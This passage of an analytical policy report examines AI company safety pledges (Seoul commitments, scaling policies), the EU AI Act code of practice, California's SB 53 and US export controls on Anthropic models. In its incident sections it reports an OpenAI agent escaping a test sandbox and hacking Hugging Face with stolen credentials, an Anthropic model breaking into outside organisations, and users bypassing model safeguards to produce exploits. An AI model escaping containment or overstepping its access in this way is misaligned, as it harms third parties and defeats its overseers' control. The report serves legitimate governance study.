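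A company's ability to act as a neutral Digital Switzerland also depends on its home state. An American cloud company might have to protect a customer in a hostile country from the US National Security Agency while remaining subject to American courts. Microsoft has opposed its government in court, challenging a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, but a company that loses such a case has to obey. AI developers that restrict how governments may use their models face a similar conflict, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

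The Tech Accord was still active in 2026. The group's summary of its annual report describes lobbying for more oversight of the trade in hacking tools (Cybersecurity Tech Accord, 2026). The group also maintains a "thermometer" of international cybersecurity, which it set at 95 degrees Celsius in 2026 to indicate growing instability. The reading is the group's own judgement and cannot show what would have happened without the accord. The group has also recently asked governments to align their cybersecurity regulations. That might improve security, and it would also reduce the cost of complying with different national rules. Flohr and colleagues found an interest in reducing that cost in all ten of the most active companies they studied.

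## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising the British and South Korean governments that they would publish policies for managing severe risks from their models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they set themselves. Four more companies joined later. Like the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the commitments are voluntary and nobody inspects the signatories. But they required each company to publish a document by a deadline, so outsiders could check at least part of what was promised.

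Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a policy by December 2025, including the five best-resourced American developers. Four of those five have since weakened the promise to stop, which was the most demanding part of the pledge.

### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

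In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52% overall and only 17% for protecting model weights. A low score can mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

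In October 2023 the G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It had no reporting scheme until February 2025, when companies could begin answering a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive reports by mid-2026, while Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had submitted none.

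Neither the White House commitments nor the Hiroshima code required a company to state in advance what would make it stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced that idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own by the time of the Seoul summit, so all three were already doing what they pledged there. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that the Seoul pledge drew on these three policies. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, METR and Anthropic were norm entrepreneurs, and the two host governments took up the norm they had promoted.

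Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea on 21–22 May 2024. Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Magic and Nvidia from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China joined later. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), the law firm Freshfields considered it particularly significant that both American and Chinese companies had signed.

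The Chinese government did not sign the summit's declaration, although it had signed the one at Bletchley. Twenty-seven states and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The companies were therefore setting their thresholds before governments had agreed on any.

### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the pledge in a database of AI policies, requires a company to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The company must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how it chose them. It must also describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, the companies promised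 "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

Suppose a developer decides that none of its models should be able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It tests each new model for this ability. If a model has it, the developer adds filters to block dangerous requests and better security to prevent theft. If users can still get round the filters and the developer has no better safeguard, it must stop.

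Each company chooses its own threshold, so a company with a lax one could keep this promise while taking risks that a more cautious competitor would refuse. The pledge calls for advice from "trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, but gives them no veto. Companies may also withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

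The introduction further qualifies the commitments by allowing the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided the companies explain the changes publicly. Those paragraphs include the promise to stop, which is in paragraph IV. On a generous reading, a company can therefore drop that promise and still honour the pledge, as long as it gives its reasons and continues to manage its risks effectively. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it stays below its thresholds but must still stay below them. The wording supports either reading, and the signatories created no body to decide between them.

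### Who published a policy

The deadline was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The table groups all twenty signatories by when they first published a policy on severe risks. It follows METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, as of December 2025.

| First publication | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
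| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| 1–10 February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft, completed in August 2025) |
| By December 2025 | Nvidia |
| Related documents only | IBM, Samsung |
| None by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Six companies published in the ten days up to the deadline. This is good evidence that the pledge influenced them, since it is hard to think of another reason for so many to publish at once.

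The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies just after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled the pledge in full. Six of the sixteen had published no policy on severe risks, so at least four of those that had published one, including Meta and xAI, also fell short. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

Some of the missing policies never appeared. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety policy. Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not done so by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its index, and neither had Mistral. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies supply such a policy to regulators, so it may have an unpublished one, but the Seoul pledge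 called for publication.

### How far the policies match the pledge

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published policies. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Cohere had none of the three. The Seoul pledge calls for all of them, but only six companies, less than a third of the signatories, had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

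METR recorded whether a policy contained each element but did not grade it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and the Seoul pledge did not require AI companies to match them. Comparing AI companies with one another is therefore more useful. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, including who decides, who audits and who can object, where the best practices would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies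 could close much of that gap by adopting one another's practices, without new research.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Someone reading such a policy can't predict what the company will do, and may be unable to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

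The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators of safety. In July 2026 Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The separate grades for safety frameworks allow a rough test of whether signing the Seoul pledge made a difference. Zhipu, which signed but didn't publish a policy, received a D-, the same as Alibaba Cloud, which hadn't signed. Mistral, which also signed without publishing a policy, received an F, the same as DeepSeek, another non-signatory. The companies that signed without publishing a policy did no better than those that hadn't signed, though four companies are too few to prove much.

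### Exceptions for rivals

The Seoul pledge contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Several companies have nonetheless written one into their own policies.

Anthropic's exception is older than the pledge. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

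Google DeepMind revised its framework around the time of the Paris deadline. It wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

OpenAI followed in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The Future of Life Institute describes a narrower exception, under which OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, the company publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than its rivals'. OpenAI's announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks.

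Even with such conditions, these clauses could lower standards across the industry. If one company releases a model without a certain safeguard, a second might relax its own version slightly, and a third might cite the second as a reason to do the same. The second and third may still be more careful than the first, but all three end up with weaker safeguards than before. Stelling and colleagues warn that safeguards could weaken collectively in this way when companies measure their risks against those of competitors.

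### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published the third version of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The company kept its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. But it moved some stronger measures, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

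The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. An Anthropic executive told *Time*, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

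The company also argued that its old policy gave staff a reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including significant risks from models it uses only internally. It has also let outsiders examine some of this work, although the Seoul pledge requires a company only to explain what part outsiders play, if any. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

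Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and then used its exception for rivals, it would have had an incentive to understate the danger of its models. They therefore preferred an honest retreat with more disclosure. But they worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without disclosing more in return. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that a company that sees the problem as collective should campaign harder for regulation.

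The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's index were harsher. The index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the experts called this a "moving goalpost".

Gan's model only partly supports Anthropic's argument. In the model, a company that slows down alone still reduces the risk of catastrophe, though by much less than a common rule would. The conclusion that pausing alone could make the world less safe also depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it, which outsiders can't easily confirm.

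The stronger reply is that the Seoul pledge was already a collective promise. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. If Anthropic had trusted them to keep that promise, it would have had less reason to abandon its own, although DeepSeek and some other developers had never signed.

### When a model approached a threshold

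In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its models after concluding that an unreleased system, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its own policy. Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error. It also suspended much of its research on Astra and cyberattacks until the work could meet a tougher security standard.

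OpenAI paused without waiting for its competitors to stop, which weakens the claim that no company can realistically pause alone. But the pause was limited, and by December 2026 OpenAI had released Astra. The company was also rewriting its framework just as its models approached the framework's highest thresholds. It said the changes tightened its standards, but thresholds offer outsiders little assurance if a company can revise them when a model reaches them.

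A few weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. None offered to go first, and each wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

### Paris and New Delhi

Later summits asked the companies for little that would have strengthened the Seoul pledge. The agenda had already begun to broaden at Seoul, where the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* found some merit in the complaint that this diluted the original purpose.

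The Paris summit of February 2025 mattered to the companies mainly as the deadline set at Seoul. Its declaration focused on inclusive and sustainable AI. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Governments obtained no new pledge on frontier safety and set no new deadline for the companies that had missed the first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

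In February 2026, leading developers and several Indian companies accepted the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to share aggregated data about how people use AI and to test models better in different languages and cultural settings. The commitments could be useful, particularly for countries that the leading companies have neglected, but they do not address when a company should stop developing or deploying a model.

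Companies have continued to sign new pledges. Major developers reached the September 2026 accord with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), and several leading companies signed ten principles for responsible development in December (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### A norm or a signature?

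Publishing a safety policy has spread much as a norm would. One company had such a policy in September 2023, three had one by the Seoul summit, and at least eleven did by the Paris deadline, if xAI's draft counts. The five best-resourced American developers, which are critical adopters, are all among the twelve of twenty signatories with a policy, so the result is stronger than it may look. California and the European Union have since built legal duties on these policies. This fits an argument from supporters of voluntary commitments, reported in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that such commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in action.

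Mistral and the Chinese signatories missed the deadline, and the pledge gave nobody a way to penalise them. It also did not require customers or suppliers to avoid them, whereas the Kimberley Process bars its members from trading rough diamonds with outsiders.

The promise to stop has fared worse. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped the promise, which by Finnemore and Sikkink's test is a sign that the norm had some force. But four leading companies loosened the promise within about eighteen months of the first deadline, so this was not a norm cascade.

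The difference probably comes from how much a company must give up to keep each promise and how easily others can check that it has. A company can write a policy in a few months, and anyone can see whether it is on the company's website. A company that stops work on a valuable model could lose its place in the market, and outsiders usually cannot see the test results that would show whether it should have stopped.

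## The EU code of practice and California's SB 53

Two laws have made parts of the Seoul pledge legally binding on the largest developers and added penalties. The European Union's AI Act has applied to frontier models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

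Most frontier companies sell in the EU but are based elsewhere, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. By early December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 had led to a publicly reported fine against a frontier company.

### The AI Act's rules for frontier models

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. A general-purpose model is one that can perform many different tasks, and the Act sorts these models mainly by how much computation went into training them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, the basic duties start at 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Above that threshold, a company must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

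At 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times more, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also place smaller models in this category. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

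The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. Generative AI was still new when legislators wrote these rules, so they left the details to a code of practice.

### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code with advice from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must show the AI Office that they meet the Act's requirements in some other way. Signing therefore gives a company a fairly predictable way to comply with the law, which the Seoul pledge could not do.

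Under the safety chapter, a signatory writes a safety framework, applies it to each model and sends the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. The signatory also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges that the model meets them. This is close to the promise to stop, which four leading companies have loosened, but a regulator can now demand the evidence behind a company's judgement.

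Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories. Even so, the European Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. Both companies still have to obey the Act. xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter, which is the closest to the Seoul pledge, was not the hardest part for a company to accept. xAI had already promised to write a safety policy, whereas copyright rules affect the data that every developer needs.

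### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, which it still prefers to formal action. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. Sixty independent experts advise it and the national authorities, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

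The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than thirty recipients. In September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

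In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI uses to as late as December 2027. The delay did not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Understaffing may matter more. Lawfare cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030.

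The US government has also pressured the EU. In April 2025 its mission in Brussels wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code. That August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and in December the US trade representative named European firms, including Mistral, that could face retaliation. Most of these threats concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms. The Commission began enforcing its rules for frontier models on schedule, but the threats may make it more cautious about fining an American company.

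### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true numbers are probably higher because developers seldom disclose how much computation they use, but the EU's threshold clearly covers more models.

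SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new frontier model and protect employees who warn the authorities of danger.

| | EU Act and code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
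| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by AI, loss of control |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Outside testing | Required, with exceptions | The company discloses whether it used any |
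| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation |
| Removal from the market | Possible | Not provided for |

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework but does not set a required level of safety for its models. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also rewrite a framework as long as they publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change.

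A dispute that month tested SB 53's requirement that companies follow their published frameworks. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reported an allegation that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it. Such a dispute would have led only to a bad grade from a campaign group under the Seoul pledge. SB 53 lets a state prosecutor take it up, although a vaguely worded framework will be hard to enforce in court.

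### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how the two laws work. OpenAI's agent escaped from an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw.

SB 53 did not cover the hack, an omission that the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the incidents that companies must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the hack caused none of these. The EU code defines reportable incidents more broadly and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days. OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

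The AI Office then asked for more information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, one of whose models had broken into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. One difficulty is that the Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agent escaped during a test.

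California has also acted through its attorney general, Rob Bonta, who served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued the company on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its business practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

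Public nuisance and deception were grounds for lawsuits long before SB 53. A company's home jurisdiction can therefore use its general laws, courts and investigators against the company even when its AI statute has a gap.

### How companies shaped the two texts

SB 53 is a reduced version of Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and placed duties on the operators of large computing clusters. The industry fought SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has neither provision. Legislators added compulsory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 and then removed them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by technology companies.

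New York also scaled back its RAISE Act before it was signed in December 2025. The final version dropped a ban on deploying models that posed too great a risk, along with compulsory outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect", in which the final text of SB 53 became the benchmark and other bills moved towards it. Illinois is an exception because its SB 315 requires outside audits. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws, and similar bills are pending in Michigan and Massachusetts.

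In Europe the companies concentrated on the code, arguing that compulsory outside evaluation went further than the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led the drafting group on reducing risks, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

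Companies also influenced these laws by example. In 2025, Anthropic published a template for a transparency law, and CSIS found that its main elements (a published framework, risk assessment and steps to reduce risk) appear in nearly every text it compared. Most of the leading companies already had frameworks, so these elements would add relatively little to their work. Legislators mostly dropped the rules that would have let someone outside the company decide whether to release a model. This is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation, but also with legislators being unsure how to test a frontier model and relying on the best existing practice.

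OpenAI's change of position is harder to interpret. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen the law after the Hugging Face incident. It may have wanted to raise its rivals' costs, but the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so tightening them would burden OpenAI and its largest competitors, not small ones. If OpenAI expected a lawsuit, it also had good reason to appear cooperative.

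### Why one state matters, and whether Congress will let it

With SB 53, a single legislature regulates most of the companies whose adoption of international norms is critical. Their executives, researchers and records are mostly in California, so the state's courts can question the people who decided to release a model. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

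Even when a US state is a company's home jurisdiction, Congress can override its laws, and the Trump administration has wanted it to. Legislators dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill in 2025. On 11 December that year, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

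The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this. Such measures can still affect state law. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since Colorado had already postponed the 2024 act once.

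In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those subjects include the core of SB 53 and the most demanding part of the Illinois law.

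On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave stricter state laws in place. The Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, so this version has become more likely to pass there. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would override state AI laws but also require developers to guard against catastrophic risks. By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals, and SB 53 remained in force.

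### Access to a market and control at home

The EU can impose far larger fines than California and can take a model off its market. But a company can avoid most of these penalties by leaving the EU market, and some have already held products back. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of uncertainty about European regulation, but it kept developing them.

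A developer based in San Francisco would have to move its headquarters to escape California's authority, not just stop selling there, and its researchers might not follow. California also has a better chance of finding out what happens inside a company before a release, because potential whistleblowers live there.

The EU has the advantage of covering foreign companies, including Chinese ones that want European customers. Washington can threaten tariffs over the AI Act but cannot repeal it, while Congress could end SB 53 with one vote in each chamber. The EU and California work better together, because the EU can impose heavy penalties for conduct that a Californian investigation uncovers.

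### Do EU rules spread by themselves?

Anu Bradford, a law professor, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules through markets. Companies must meet the EU's standards to sell in its large market, and if making separate versions costs too much, they apply those standards everywhere. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, often because companies that already comply want their competitors at home to do the same.

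Frontier AI fits this theory only in part. A company usually trains a large model once and uses the same model in many countries, so it gains little by testing it less carefully for Americans. It also gains little by protecting the model's weights less carefully in one country, because a thief can take them from the least secure copy. Release is easier to vary by country, since a company can launch a model in the United States first, block European users or add filters that depend on the user's location.

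CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why American and European rules look alike. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the state laws copied that threshold rather than the lower European one. Several people were also involved in both American and European efforts. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he helped lead work on the code, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the code and co-wrote the report on which California based its new approach. The industry's concentration also contributed to the similarity, because the same few companies advised every government.

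The dates are also evidence against the theory. The first company frameworks are older than the code, so a close match between them may only mean that the code's drafters borrowed from the companies. American legislators have not copied the most distinctive parts of the EU rules, such as the duty to consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A company adopting one of those distinctive parts worldwide would be better evidence for a Brussels effect. Google DeepMind came close in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the risks in its global framework, two months after the code had listed it. The timing suggests the code may have prompted the addition, but the company had been studying manipulation for years and might have added it anyway.

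## The United States as home government

In June 2026 the US federal government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models from customers worldwide. California can question the people who decide to release a model, and the European Union can keep a model off its market, but neither can force a worldwide withdrawal. The federal government can also decide which foreigners may use American models and whether American companies may agree with each other to slow down.

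President Trump's administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI developers, and Trump still opposes federal legislation on frontier AI. But during 2026 the administration penalised Anthropic for restricting its models too much, then stopped the company from distributing models that officials considered too dangerous. It also persuaded OpenAI to limit a release and signed a safety accord with six companies.

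### Early access under the June order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets the government examine powerful models before their developers share them widely. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

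A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. A trusted partner might be a bank or a power company that uses the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own software. The order sets no waiting period before a public release.

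The scheme is voluntary, and under one clause nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It is also narrower than the Seoul pledge or the EU code, because its test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for its review. PPC Land, a trade news site, quotes a consultant who says that Trump was due to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the version with a shorter review period. It isn't clear whether these three had objected to the earlier draft, but the industry influenced the terms of its own review.

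### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The restriction applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including foreign staff at Anthropic. The company couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, though the letter had not literally demanded a worldwide shutdown.

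The two sides disagreed about the danger. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a US company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards. Users could reportedly get the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter, says this concern and a phone call from Amazon's Andy Jassy apparently triggered the order.

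Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had responded recklessly and lost the government's trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The government did not publish the letter at the time, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

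The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to companies selling chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the method is not new but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

Mayer Brown identifies several weaknesses in the legal argument:

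- The department treated a model itself as controlled technology, although the Biden administration's rule had covered only model weights.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.
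- The order relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it restricted users from every foreign country.

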